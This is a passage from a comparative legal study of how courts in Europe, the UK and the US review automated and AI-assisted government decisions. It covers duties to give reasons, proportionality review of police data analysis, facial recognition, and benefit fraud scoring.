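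This argument is sound about the debt. If an inspector finds undeclared wages, those wages are the reason for the repayment, whatever led the inspector to open the file. But the courts disagree about the words "on the basis of". Eight rulings apply the article only where an algorithm was the sole basis for the decision, while five, including one from the Conseil d'État, also apply it where an algorithm was only part of the basis. *Algorithmes, systèmes d'IA et services publics* (2024), a report by the Défenseur des droits, France's public ombudsman, likewise takes the duties to cover algorithms that only help an official decide. This broader reading fits the Senate's aim better.

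Ducros and colleagues suggest a stronger argument for claimants. Without the notice, people cannot ask for the rules and weights, which are part of the reasons for an algorithmic decision. A court could therefore treat a missing notice as a failure to give reasons, which is a recognised ground for annulment. They acknowledge the difficulty that an agency must give ordinary reasons without being asked but need only explain its algorithm on request.

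### When missing reasons do not matter

Under section 39(2) no. 3 of Germany's 1976 act, an authority need not give reasons for acts it issues with the help of automatic equipment if the circumstances of the case do not call for them. The act contains a similar exemption from the duty to hear the person first. In the 1970s, it was hard to include individual reasons in thousands of machine-printed notices. Software can now do this, and Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report that a leading commentary, by Ulrich Stelkens, calls the exemption "dead law" (*totes Recht*). They add that courts should read it narrowly in any case, and that reasons are more useful when software is opaque. Parliament has nevertheless kept the exemption, and the Tax Code contains the same one.

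The more important limits, which lawyers call harmless-error rules, apply to all decisions. One of them, section 46 of the German act, can save a decision that lacks reasons or one that software issued without permission. A German authority may also supply missing reasons until the end of the last court hearing on the facts.

Article 21-octies of Italy's Law 241/1990 similarly protects a decision if the law left the authority no choice and the outcome clearly could not have been different. But Italian judges have been reluctant to treat reasons as a mere formality. In February 2024 the Council of State repeated that reasons are "an irreplaceable safeguard of substantive legality". Judges have still excused missing reasons in some cases where the statute dictated the result. Spanish courts annul an administrative act for a formal defect only if the act lacks something indispensable to its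 purpose or the defect left the person unable to defend themselves.

French law treats the duty to state reasons separately from the correctness of those reasons. An authority cannot add a missing statement of reasons later, but since the *Hallal* ruling of 2004 it may ask the court to replace a wrong ground with a right one, if the authority would have made the same decision on that ground and the person loses no procedural protection. A French office could refuse an application on the ground that the applicant's turnover was too high, learn in court that the software had misread the figure, and then defend the refusal because the application was late.

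These rules make sense for fixed conditions, because sending a case back would only lead the office to refuse the same application with a better explanation. They work badly for decisions that involve discretion or a learned model, because a court cannot easily tell what the authority would have done without the mistake. When an agency decides large numbers of cases, being allowed to explain itself in court also gives it less reason to explain itself to people who never sue.

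### Reasons in England and the United States

English common law imposes no general duty to give reasons. Many statutes impose one, and judges require reasons when withholding them would be unfair. In *Doody* (1993), the House of Lords held that prisoners serving life sentences were entitled to know why the Home Secretary had set the minimum period they must serve. The claim to reasons is stronger when the consequences are more serious and the decision would otherwise be harder to challenge.

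Where the duty to give reasons applies, the reasons must be "proper, adequate and intelligible", as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Dover District Council v CPRE Kent* (2017). English judges are also reluctant to accept reasons given late. In *Ermakov* (1995), the Court of Appeal refused to let a council defend a housing decision with an officer's affidavit that gave different reasons from the original letter. But England too has a harmless-error rule. Since 2015 the High Court must normally refuse a remedy if the outcome would very probably have been much the same.

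How these principles apply to software remains uncertain. Very few British disputes over government AI have reached a full judgment, according to Tomlinson and McGurk's *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Law*. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, has taken up the subject and describes automated decision-making as arguably "the most significant current challenge in public law".

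US federal agencies must give a brief statement of grounds when they deny a written application, and *Goldberg* requires a welfare agency to state its reasons and evidence before it cuts off support. The most distinctive American rule, from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), is that an agency must defend its decision in court on the grounds it relied on when it decided. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates investment markets, had blocked a company's managers from benefiting from shares they bought during a reorganisation, saying that earlier court rulings required this. The Supreme Court found that they did not. The Commission's lawyers then defended the order on the basis of its expertise, but the Court refused to consider this new ground.

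The case went back to the Commission, which reached the same result with new reasons, and the Court upheld that decision in 1947. The outcome may therefore stay the same under Chenery, but the agency, rather than its lawyers, must work out the justification. In that respect American law is stricter than German law, which lets an authority add reasons during the lawsuit, or French law, which lets it substitute a ground.

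*State Farm* (1983) sets the standard that an agency's reasons must meet. The government had dropped a requirement that new cars have either airbags or automatic seat belts, because manufacturers planned to fit belts that passengers could detach. The Supreme Court set the decision aside as "arbitrary and capricious", partly because the government had never considered requiring airbags alone. An agency fails this test if it relies on factors Congress did not intend, ignores an important aspect of the problem, contradicts its own evidence or offers an explanation too implausible to be the product of expertise. *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI*, by Orbea and Froude, summarises the test as a rule that agencies "must show their work".

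### Mrs Lupin's tax notice

One of the study's hypothetical cases applies these rules to a machine-learning model. Mrs Lupin had the same income and paid the same tax in 2022 as in 2021. The tax office sends her a notice demanding more tax for 2022 and a penalty for alleged fraud. The notice comes from the Income Variations Targeting System, a data-mining program trained on past government records to spot signs of fraud. The office cannot explain why the program picked her.

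She would probably defeat the notice everywhere in Europe, but on different grounds. De Bellis, in *Automated Administrative Restrictive Decisions*, sorts the legal systems into two groups. In Italy, Spain, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, a court would annul the notice because it lacks reasons. In Germany, Estonia and France, the court would look at whether the office can prove its claim.

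The German tax court investigates the facts itself. It would order the office to break down its calculation and would not accept the program's flag as a justification. It would then examine Mrs Lupin's accounts, ask her for evidence on any disputed point and set the correct tax in its judgment. She could not sue for an explanation alone. The fraud charge would follow the rules of criminal procedure, under which the program's output has no value as evidence.

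In France, the tax office must show that a correction is justified. It should also have sent Mrs Lupin a proposal with reasons and let her comment before it demanded payment. Lanna expects the court to quash the notice, although Mrs Lupin would not get the source code, because French law protects methods for detecting offences. In Austria, the Federal Finance Court would have to establish the facts and write its own reasons, and it could not adopt the program's result without examining it.

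A Dutch court would annul the notice or pause the case so that the tax office could repair its reasoning. Anthony, the British expert, expects a court to quash the notice because fairness clearly requires an authority to give reasons for a penalty. His answer assumes judicial review, but an ordinary income tax assessment would go to a specialist tax tribunal, which can reduce the bill itself.

American law is less favourable to taxpayers than Chenery might suggest. Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman point to the tax service's internal appeal, in which a human must explain the decision or withdraw it. If that appeal failed, Mrs Lupin could take a federal income tax claim to the US Tax Court, which decides afresh how much she owes. Because the Tax Court does this, a federal appeals court held in *QinetiQ* (2017) that the tax service need not justify its notice by the usual standards for agency decisions.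 A statute requires the notice to describe the basis of the claim, but a poor description does not invalidate the notice.

Courts in several of these countries thus care less about reasons when they can work out the right answer themselves. This mostly helps Mrs Lupin, who cares more about no longer having to pay than about getting an explanation of the data mining. But she must go through a lawsuit, with her accounts open to inspection, before anyone tells her what the tax office thinks she did.

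### What EU law adds

Mrs Lupin might also turn to Article 86 of the EU's AI Act. It gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation when an authority or company bases a decision on output from certain "high-risk" AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also applies when an official made the decision with the system's help.

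The act's list of high-risk uses, however, leaves out much fraud detection. De Bellis and Parona, the study's experts on the EU, conclude that Mrs Lupin could not invoke Article 86 because the list excludes AI that detects financial fraud. Their conclusion is probably right, but the exclusion they cite is part of the entry on credit scoring. A better explanation is that no entry covers tax assessment, and a recital excludes the administrative work of tax offices from the law enforcement category.

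The distinction matters for benefits because a separate entry in the list of high-risk systems covers AI that authorities use to assess eligibility for public assistance, or to reduce, revoke or reclaim it, and that entry has no exception for fraud. De Bellis applies the fraud exclusion to a program that flags unemployed people as possible fraudsters. On the wording of the list, that program could well be high-risk if the agency uses it to reclaim money. She also mentions an exemption for systems that only prepare an assessment, but it does not cover systems that profile individuals.

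The GDPR offers another route by giving a person subject to an automated decision the right, under Article 15, to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit check. She wanted to know how the credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet, had assessed her, and the agency invoked trade secrecy.

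The Court held that she has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, because she could not understand it. The Court suggested that the agency might tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result. If the agency claims a trade secret, it must show the material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests case by case. Austrian law could not impose a blanket ban on access in such cases.

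The ruling can also be used against public authorities, since the GDPR binds them too. An office with a learned model could tell the applicant that she would have passed if she had traded for three years instead of one. Together with *SCHUFA*, which treats a score as a decision if the recipient draws strongly on it, the ruling could reach many systems that officials nominally supervise. But the GDPR lets member states restrict the right by statute to protect interests such as taxation, so Mrs Lupin may not be able to rely on it either. National law determines whether a missing explanation makes a decision invalid, since neither the GDPR article nor Article 86 provides that it does.

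### Can a learned model supply legal reasons?

If the tax office overcame the secrecy and showed Mrs Lupin exactly which data raised her score, she might find that the program had learned to give higher scores to people whose income stays the same for two years while prices rise. She would then have a full explanation of the score but still no legal reason to pay, because tax law makes her liable for tax on what she earned, not for being similar to people who concealed income.

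Legal reasons connect facts about a person to a condition in the law, rather than describing the process that produced the decision. Human officials do not have to explain how their brains reached a decision, and an authority need not explain the inner workings of a neural network if it can state the facts, the rule and how the facts meet the rule. On this view, requiring complete technical transparency would burden the authority without giving the person the justification she is owed.

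The French tax administration's search for undeclared swimming pools shows how this can work. A machine-learning model picks out likely pools on aerial photographs, and an official checks the image against the owner's declaration. The reason for the extra tax is the pool, and the owner can deny that it exists without knowing which pixels led the model to it. Mrs Lupin's program differs because it points to no fact that anyone could check. Parona makes the same distinction for EU institutions, which must give reasons under Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. They would breach that duty if they merely deferred to a program whose parameters do not reveal the grounds for its output.

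A learned model can justify opening an inquiry more easily than making a final decision. The hard cases arise when the law requires a prediction, such as whether a job seeker is likely to find work without help. The score then measures something close to the legal question, and the authority cannot replace it with a plain fact. The authority could still give reasons if it named the circumstances that counted, explained why they bear on the question and had evidence that the model predicts well for people like the applicant. An official who disagrees with the score should be able to explain why in the same terms.

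The model's inner workings still matter. If a model relied on nationality, a tidy set of legal reasons would hide this. A commentary summarised by the Center for Progressive Reform, an American research group, warns that an agency can in effect rely on an improper factor without knowing it. Reasons given to one person will rarely expose this, but an audit might.

### Who wrote the reasons?

Language models remove the practical difficulty of writing reasons, because they can turn a case file and a result into a fluent letter within seconds. Governments already give officials such tools. The French state has been developing Albert, an assistant that can find rules and draft summaries for staff, since 2023. Baden-Württemberg in Germany uses F13, a program that helps officials search and write documents.

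No legal system requires officials to write the text of their decisions themselves. Ministers sign letters that civil servants wrote, and German offices have used standard paragraphs for decades. The reasons count as the authority's own if someone with the power to decide adopted them before the decision. In 2025 a British tax judge, Christopher McNall, disclosed that Microsoft's Copilot had summarised the documents for a ruling on a procedural application. He said he had weighed the arguments and framed the order entirely himself. An official who decides a case, has a model draft the letter and corrects the draft is in much the same position.

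A language model may be used to write reasons for a result that something else produced. Section 39 of the German act requires the authority to state the grounds that led to its decision. If a scoring system rejects an application, a language model writes three persuasive paragraphs about the statute, and an official signs the letter, those grounds are missing. The defect matters most where the authority has discretion, as it often will under Bavaria's new law, because the letter then describes a weighing of the case that never took place.

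American lawyers reach a similar conclusion through *Chenery*, which bars agencies from justifying decisions after the fact. A contribution to a symposium on AI at Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, argues that a model's explanation must therefore match the reasoning it actually followed. This is difficult to guarantee. Some models write out intermediate steps before they answer, but Elliot Ping, another contributor, considers the technique too immature to solve the problem.

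Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, take the argument furthest. They respond to a 2025 proposal from the DOGE Service, the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit, to use AI to help repeal half of all federal regulations. The plan gave a human 12 minutes to review each proposed repeal. They argue that an agency that merely approves what a model chose and wrote has abandoned its duty to deliberate. They also think the agency must explain why it chose the model, what instructions it gave and why it trusts the output, as agencies already must for mathematical models.

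Ascher and Lewis base part of their case on the mistakes language models make, such as inventing facts or overlooking evidence in long files, which they match neatly to the errors that *State Farm* condemned. This part will weaken as models improve, but their argument about deliberation does not depend on error rates. An agency that nobody in particular directs has given no reasons of its own, even if the model's reasons are excellent. Ascher and Lewis admit that their example is extreme. A former general counsel of DOGE has written that agencies will still need lawyers and policy experts to do substantial work.

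Officials can also invent reasons. An official may reject an applicant out of dislike and then find a respectable ground, and courts usually examine the process and the file rather than the official's actual motives. Software has an advantage here if the authority keeps the instructions to the model, its first draft, the official's corrections and a record of the time between draft and signature. These would show a judge more than officials usually reveal about their own thinking.

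Without records of how a decision was drafted, language models will make empty reasons harder to detect. French courts have long treated stock phrases as a sign that nobody considered the individual case. A language model can mention the applicant's street, staff and worst month of trading in every letter, whether or not these details affected the decision. A judge who suspects they did not would have to ask the authority for the drafts.

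## How do courts weigh an AI system's benefit against its intrusion?

Courts in continental Europe use a proportionality test, which asks whether a measure is suitable, necessary and not excessive for its aim. An authority can give excellent reasons for a decision and still fail this test because of how it reached the decision. For example, a police force could fully explain why it searched a whole town's phone records to catch one burglar, but the search would still be excessive. Prussian administrative judges developed the test in the late nineteenth century to limit the police. English judges apply it mainly when human rights are at stake, and American judges have only partial equivalents.

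### The steps of the test

A German court that reviews an intrusive measure asks four things in order:

- Does the measure pursue a legitimate aim?
- Is it suitable, meaning that it can contribute to the aim?
- Is it necessary, meaning that no milder measure would work equally well?
- Is it proportionate in the strict sense, meaning that the harm to the people affected is not out of proportion to the benefit?

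Police software usually passes the early steps of the proportionality test. Preventing crime is a legitimate aim, a program that finds some leads contributes to it, and officers reading files by hand would find fewer. The dispute therefore tends to be about the last step, whether the benefit justifies the intrusion, as it was in the leading German case.

### The police databases of Hesse and Hamburg

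In 2017 the state of Hesse bought Gotham, an analysis program from the American company Palantir, and ran it under the name hessenDATA. The program combined three police databases with other material, such as the contents of seized phones. The databases covered suspects, but also people who had reported a crime, witnessed one or been in a traffic accident. The police used the program in about 14,000 cases a year, and 2,099 people had access to it by the end of 2022. The state justified it partly by citing the murders by the neo-Nazi group NSU, which had exposed how poorly police systems shared information.

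Hesse gave the program a statutory basis in 2018. Hamburg passed a nearly identical law in 2019 but never used it. Both laws allowed police to analyse stored data in "justified individual cases", either to avert a danger or as a precaution against serious offences. About 12,000 of Hesse's 14,000 yearly uses were precautionary, and the constitutional complaints succeeded against this precautionary power.

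In *Automated data analysis* (16 February 2023), the Federal Constitutional Court found the laws suitable and necessary. It accepted the Hesse government's account that investigators of terrorism and organised crime face ever larger and more varied streams of data. But it objected at the last step, when it had to decide how heavily the analysis intruded on informational self-determination, a person's right to control the use of their personal data.

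The judges saw two intrusions. The first was the police's reuse of data, which German law already regulated. A force may reuse data for the same task and to protect the same interests. It may reuse data for a new purpose if, roughly, the law could have allowed it to collect the data afresh for that purpose by equally intrusive means. But these rules date from a time when people linked the records and could read only so many. Software removes that limit and can produce something close to a full profile of a person. The judges treated this as a separate intrusion that needs its own justification.

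### What makes an analysis more or less intrusive

The severity of this second intrusion depends mainly on the data and the method. The intrusion is more severe when more data is used, especially if the law allows records about people who are not under suspicion. Information from phone tapping, intelligence services or social networks also makes it more severe, as do biometric data such as facial images. Lawmakers can reduce the intrusion by excluding such data, setting deletion dates, limiting access to a few trained officers or requiring officers to add files by hand for each search.

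An officer who enters a suspect's name to see where else it appears intrudes relatively little. An open search, in which the program looks for statistical anomalies without starting from a known fact, is much more intrusive. A program that rates how dangerous a particular person is intrudes even more, whereas one that only identifies dangerous places intrudes less. The judges also considered the error rate, the risk of discrimination and the difficulty of checking how the software made its connections. They allowed the police to use self-learning systems only with special safeguards, partly because such systems can move so far from their original programming that nobody can scrutinise them.

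The heavier the intrusion, the more the statute must demand before the police may begin:

| Weight of the analysis | What the statute must require |
|---|---|
| Serious, because the data or methods are wide | An identifiable danger to a particularly weighty interest, such as life, liberty or the security of the state |
| Less serious, because the law limits both | Either an identifiable danger to an interest of considerable weight, or a particularly weighty interest with a lower threshold of danger |
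| Slight, because the police could have learned the same by hand, only more slowly, or because the program only identifies places | Compliance with the rules on reusing data may be enough |

An identifiable danger requires specific facts showing what kind of incident is likely within a foreseeable time and who is likely to be involved, at least well enough for the police to aim the measure at those people. A tip that two known men have bought detonators could meet this standard, but general experience that burglaries increase in November could not.

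### What the judges struck down

Hesse and Hamburg had put almost no limits on data or methods, so the strictest requirement applied, and the words "justified individual case" fell far short of it. Hesse's police explained that they ran precautionary analyses only when they suspected that someone had already committed a serious offence and expected similar ones to follow. The judges replied that the statute did not contain this limit and that the practice was not aimed at an identifiable danger anyway. Hamburg had replaced "analysis" with "interpretation" to signal that it did not want self-learning software, but the judges found that the new word excluded nothing. They assessed both laws by the uses the wording permitted, including those not yet technically possible.

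The hearing showed why the judges did not rely on police restraint. The police were not labelling data by origin, although the law required it. One query to a mobile phone mast returned about 100,000 records. Hesse's interior ministry said that nobody in its case files was "uninvolved" in the police sense, because anyone officers had recorded was involved in something.

The court declared Hamburg's precautionary power void. It let Hesse keep its own until 30 September 2023, because the police were already relying on it, but imposed conditions. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023) summarises them. Officers needed a suspicion, based on specific facts, that someone had committed a particularly serious offence, and grounds to expect similar offences that would endanger life or the security of the state. They had to justify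 each analysis in writing and leave out data from phone tapping, informants and similar sources. The power to analyse data to avert a danger remained in force because the judges held the complaints against it inadmissible.

The judgment also extends the essential-matters doctrine to software. To let the police search before there is an identifiable danger, lawmakers must limit the data and methods in the statute itself and expressly exclude self-learning systems. The police may settle technical details but must publish them. Courts normally clarify vague powers as people challenge individual uses, but people seldom learn that the police have analysed their data, so publication has to compensate for the lack of lawsuits.

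### New laws and new complaints

Bäuerle's *Neues Spiel, neues Glück* (2026) describes a wave of federal and state legislation since the judgment. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), the civil-liberties group that organised the original complaints, follows the resulting cases in *Information and resources on automated data analysis*.

- **Hesse** amended its law in 2023. GFF complained again in June 2024, arguing that lawmakers had left essential rules to the police. The case is pending. In a statement to the court, Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx (2026), in *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur automatisierten Datenanalyse*, address the law's open choice of methods and its imprecise wording.
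- **Bavaria** runs Palantir's software as VeRA. According to GFF, its police did so for at least a year without any legal basis. GFF's complaint of July 2025 against the law that now exists is also pending.
- **North Rhine-Westphalia** amended its law extensively in late 2025. In February 2026 the Federal Constitutional Court declined to hear a complaint from 2022, and the police there may still use Gotham.
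- **Berlin** has a new police law that permits automated analysis. The Left and the Greens have asked the state's constitutional court to review it, as the news site netzpolitik.org reports on its topic page *Automatisierte Datenanalyse*.

The federal government wants similar powers. *Gemeinsame Stellungnahme im Rahmen der Verbändebeteiligung* (2026), a joint statement by several associations, lists the government's draft provisions, which cover the Federal Criminal Police Office, the Federal Police, prosecutors and the asylum authorities. Besides data analysis, they would allow the authorities to compare biometric data with material on the open internet. Brüning (2026), in *Der Staat als digitaler Vasall*, criticises the part on criminal investigations for setting thresholds too low and not requiring a judge's approval. GFF (2026) adds that the police could pass their data to private companies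 to train AI. The government told the Bundestag that it had not decided which software to buy.

The Bundestag and the Bundesrat, the chamber of the states, approved new powers for the Federal Police in a separate law on 25 September 2026, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Neue Befugnisse für Bundespolizei* (2026). The version that the Bundestag had voted on in July included live facial recognition, according to taz's *Bundestag beschließt Live-Gesichtserkennung* (2026).

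Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, point out that the judges explained in detail how to make an analysis less intrusive, above all by choosing which data to include, and they do not understand why legislatures make so little use of this guidance. Rohrbach (2026), in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*, finds that the federal drafts also leave questions of discrimination, human control and legal protection unanswered.

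Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, goes further than the 2023 judgment, arguing that merging the records of suspects, victims and witnesses into one permanent pool is a serious intrusion even before anyone searches it. He concludes that the current laws are unconstitutional because they set no storage limits for the pool. The argument is plausible because the judges already assess a law by what it makes possible, and a permanent pool makes every later search possible.

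### Bridges: facial recognition in Cardiff

From 2017, South Wales Police tested a system that captured the faces of passers-by on live cameras and compared them with a watchlist. The system almost immediately deleted any face that matched nobody on the list. Ed Bridges, a civil-liberties campaigner, challenged two deployments in Cardiff under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. Any interference with that right must be both "in accordance with the law" and proportionate.

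In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled for him on the first requirement. *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance* (Sales 2025), a lecture by a UK Supreme Court judge, summarises the ruling. The court found that data protection law, a national code on cameras and the force's own policies together still left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras. It also found that the force had breached its statutory duty to consider equality, because it had never checked whether the software was biased by race or sex.

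Bridges lost on proportionality because the Court of Appeal agreed with the lower court that the benefits were sufficient to justify the intrusion. It considered the effect on Bridges negligible and refused to add up the effects on everyone else the cameras had scanned, reasoning that a very slight impact does not become weightier because many people share it.

By contrast, the German judges in the 2023 judgment treat the number of people affected as one factor that makes an intrusion more serious, though they accept that the intrusion is less serious if the software discards non-matches within seconds. The German approach suits software better, because a system that affects each person only slightly can still change how a whole city is policed. If a court considers only the claimant, the effect will nearly always look negligible.

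The German court also required the legislature to write the main limits into a statute, while the English court's ruling allowed the police to fix the legal defect with better policies. South Wales Police resumed live facial recognition in 2022 after rewriting theirs.

### SyRI: a secret risk model

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to look for fraud in benefits, taxes and labour law. Agencies working together in a district could ask the social affairs ministry to combine up to 17 categories of data, including work, taxes, debts and housing, and use a risk model to flag people for possible investigation. The government kept the model and its indicators secret so that fraudsters could not adapt to them. Civil-society groups sued the government.

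On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8. The judges accepted that fighting fraud is important and that the state may use new technology to do it. But they thought a state that does so has a special responsibility to strike the right balance, and they could not tell whether the Dutch state had done so. Nobody outside the government could check the model, and the law did not require the authorities to tell people that the system had flagged them. The government had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, which raised the risk that it linked poverty or a migration background with fraud. Because of the secrecy, the court could not judge whether the safeguards against this worked. The state did not appeal.

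Secrecy therefore counted against the government when the court weighed benefit against intrusion. Claimants in the source code disputes had to establish a right to see a program, whereas in The Hague the state had to show that the intrusion was justified, and it could not do so while it kept the model hidden. Campaigners have since challenged the risk score used by the French family-benefits agency.

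### The English reasonableness test

If no human right or equality rule is involved, an English claimant who challenges the substance of a decision usually has to show that it was unreasonable. The test takes its name from a 1947 case about a cinema in Wednesbury, which the council allowed to open on Sundays only if it admitted no children under fifteen, even with an adult. The Court of Appeal upheld the condition because a reasonable authority could have imposed it. In 1984 Lord Diplock described an unreasonable decision as one so "outrageous in its defiance of logic" or morality that no sensible person who considered the question could have reached it.

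This test is harder for a claimant to meet than proportionality. The claimant has to show that the decision lies outside the range of sensible choices, so a poor choice within that range passes. The authority does not have to show that it looked for a milder measure or that the benefit justifies the harm. Supporters of proportionality have asked the courts to adopt it as the general test instead, but in *Keyu* (2015) a panel of five Supreme Court judges declined to settle the question. Della Cananea agrees with Paul Craig, an English administrative lawyer who regards the tests as distinct and would apply proportionality where rights are at stake.

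An automated benefit system failed the English rationality test in *Johnson* (2020). Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes, falls as earnings rise, and a program adds up each claimant's earnings in each monthly period. Some claimants received their salary a few days early when payday fell on a weekend or bank holiday. The program then counted two salaries in one month and none in the next, which sharply cut the first month's benefit and cost some claimants money overall. The government argued that a system for millions of people needed simple inputs, but the Court of Appeal called the result "perverse" and held the rule irrational. Sales infers that judges are unlikely to put algorithmic efficiency above the rights of individual claimants.

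The facts in *Johnson*, however, were unusually favourable to the claimants. Their hardship was serious, it resulted from the calendar rather than their earnings, and the government could have fixed it with a narrow exception. The availability of that exception alone would have been a strong argument under a proportionality test, because it was a milder measure that left the automated system in place.

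### American balancing

American lawyers know balancing best from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the 1976 case about stopping disability benefits before a full hearing. The Supreme Court told judges to consider three factors when someone demands more procedure:

- the private interest at stake;
- the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly deprive the person of it, and how far the extra safeguard would reduce that risk;
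- the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard.

In economic terms, a safeguard is worth requiring if the harm it prevents exceeds its cost. Suppose a program stops people's benefits, and a human check costs $40 per case. If the check catches a wrongful stop in three cases out of a hundred, and each would cost the recipient $2,000 before an appeal put it right, the check prevents an average of $60 in harm per case and is worth requiring. Courts rarely calculate like this. The American administrative lawyer Jerry Mashaw has criticised the economic approach for valuing accuracy while neglecting dignity, since people may want to be heard even if the result stays the same.

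*Mathews* concerns only procedure, so it can require a better hearing before a program cuts someone's benefits, but it does not govern whether the government should run the program. It also protects only life, liberty and property, so a witness whose name appears in a police analysis would have little to argue. That person would turn instead to the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, but American courts have generally not treated the analysis of records the police already lawfully hold as a new search.

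Cost-benefit analysis compares a whole measure with its alternatives. Since 1981, US presidents have required federal agencies to show that the benefits of major regulations justify their costs, and a White House office checks the calculations. An April 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget extends part of this approach to "high-impact" AI by requiring agencies to record a system's expected benefit, its costs and its possible effects on privacy and civil rights. But individuals usually cannot enforce such instructions in court.

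American balancing is stricter than proportionality in one respect, because the agency must support the claimed benefit with evidence. The suitability step in Germany requires only that a measure can help. The state of Hesse passed it without having to prove how many crimes its program had prevented. A court that accepts the benefit this readily can weigh only the harm carefully.

### Mrs Fritz's bus stop

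One hypothetical case in the 2026 study removes the privacy issue. A city reorganises its bus network and consults the public online. Mrs Fritz, who has used the buses for years, asks the city to keep the stop near her home. An outside company's language model, whose workings are secret, analyses the comments together with route and population data and draws up a new map. The city adopts it unchanged, calling it efficient, rational and sustainable. Mrs Fritz's stop moves 900 metres away.

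Proportionality is of little help to someone challenging a map of bus stops, because she has no right to a particular stop for a court to weigh. According to the German expert report, she would probably struggle even to get a hearing, since German courts require claimants to assert a right of their own and planning rules protect the public in general. In Austria, no court would hear her. In Spain and Estonia, she can file a complaint, which can lead to a review of the map but cannot annul it.

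In other legal systems, she could challenge how the city made its decision. In the Netherlands, the secrecy of the model conflicts with the duty to give reasons. An American court might find the map arbitrary for a similar reason, although she would have no due process claim. Italian judges can examine both how the program was built and whether its result is rational. In France, she could bring an annulment action and might see the code if this revealed no business secrets.

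Under English law, she might win without proving that the map itself is irrational. An authority that consults the public must consider the responses conscientiously before it decides, and nobody at the city can explain how her comment affected the result. The city may also have fettered its discretion by adopting whatever the model produced. She could make both arguments without access to the model, by proving that officials changed nothing and cannot say why.

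A passenger challenging the city's transit map would find irrationality difficult to prove unless the map contradicted the city's own documents. If the model had treated a closed bridge as open, she could show the mistake from the street plan. If it had moved her stop to shorten the journeys of 2,000 other passengers, a court would regard that as an ordinary policy choice, whether a planner or a program had made it. Even if she won, the city would normally only have to decide again, and it could choose the same map after reading her comment.

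### Does proportionality give judges too much power?

Critics usually object to the last step, balancing, because no common unit measures privacy against safety, whereas suitability and necessity depend partly on facts. In 1988, the American judge Antonin Scalia compared such balancing to asking "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy". The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected that judges lack rational standards for it, so they end up making choices that belong to parliament.

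The German legal theorist Robert Alexy proposed a formula for this weighing. A court rates the intrusion and the benefit as light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4). It multiplies each rating by the reliability of the underlying assumptions, which is 1 if they are certain, 1/2 if plausible and 1/4 if merely not evidently false. If the two interests matter equally in the abstract, it then divides the intrusion's score by the benefit's. The intrusion is excessive if the result is above 1, and the choice is left to the legislature if it is exactly 1.

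Applying the formula to Hesse gives much the same answers as the judgment. An unlimited analysis is a serious intrusion (4). Preventing a serious crime is also worth 4, but without an identifiable danger, the assumption that the search will prevent one is weighted at only 1/4, which reduces the benefit to 1. Dividing the intrusion by the benefit gives 4, and the law fails. If the statute limits the data and methods until the intrusion is light (1), the result is 1, and lawmakers may allow the search. If the statute instead keeps the unlimited analysis but requires an identifiable danger, the law stands when a judge treats the danger as certain (a result of 1) and falls when the judge calls it plausible (a result of 2). The judge must still decide how certain the danger is, because the formula does not determine this.

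The German judges set out which limits on police data analysis would lower the threshold for using it, and left lawmakers to choose the combination. Lawmakers could also keep wide powers and accept a strict threshold, so the court did not decide whether the analysis was worth having. The English test also involves judgement, since "perverse" is no more exact than "disproportionate", and it requires the court to explain less.

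Lawmakers might reasonably complain that they never know what the constitution allows. Bäuerle counts almost three dozen earlier constitutional rulings on the information powers of the security authorities, and two of the new laws are already before the court. The complaint is weak when it comes to data, because the judgment lists concrete ways to narrow the pool of data. It is stronger for AI, because the judges required special safeguards for self-learning systems without specifying them. Pfeffer (2026), in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts*, finds that many of the constitutional limits are still unsettled and thinks analysis tools will usually be high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act.

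## How can people challenge a system in court, and who must prove what?

A judge can weigh a system's benefit against its intrusion only if someone brings a case and the court has enough facts. Risk scores make both difficult, because people rarely learn their own score and the agency holds nearly all the evidence. In France, campaigners have tried to overcome these obstacles by suing over the score that the national family-benefits fund gives every household it pays.

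### A score for every household

France's family benefits fund (*Caisse nationale des allocations familiales*, CNAF) oversees the local offices that pay child, housing and low-income benefits. Every month its software uses data on more than 32 million people to calculate over 13 million scores, according to ENAR's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), a statement from the organisations behind the lawsuit. Inspectors use the scores to choose whom to check. They also check people whose records conflict or whom another body has reported, according to CNAF (2026).

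The score runs from 0 to 1 and estimates how likely it is that the fund has overpaid a household. The version in use until the end of 2025 estimated the chance of an overpayment above €600 that had lasted more than six months. It was a simple learned model in which each characteristic multiplied the odds of such an overpayment by a fixed number, called an odds ratio. The odds are the chance that there is an overpayment divided by the chance that there is not. If a household with a score of 0.65 gained a characteristic with an odds ratio of 2, its score would rise to 0.79. Low income, unemployment and disability benefits all raise the score.

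### Suing over the system itself

Objecting to the score usually doesn't help recipients contest a demand for repayment, as the rulings that Ducros and colleagues collected show. An annulment action is another option because it can target a general decision, such as the decision to score everyone.

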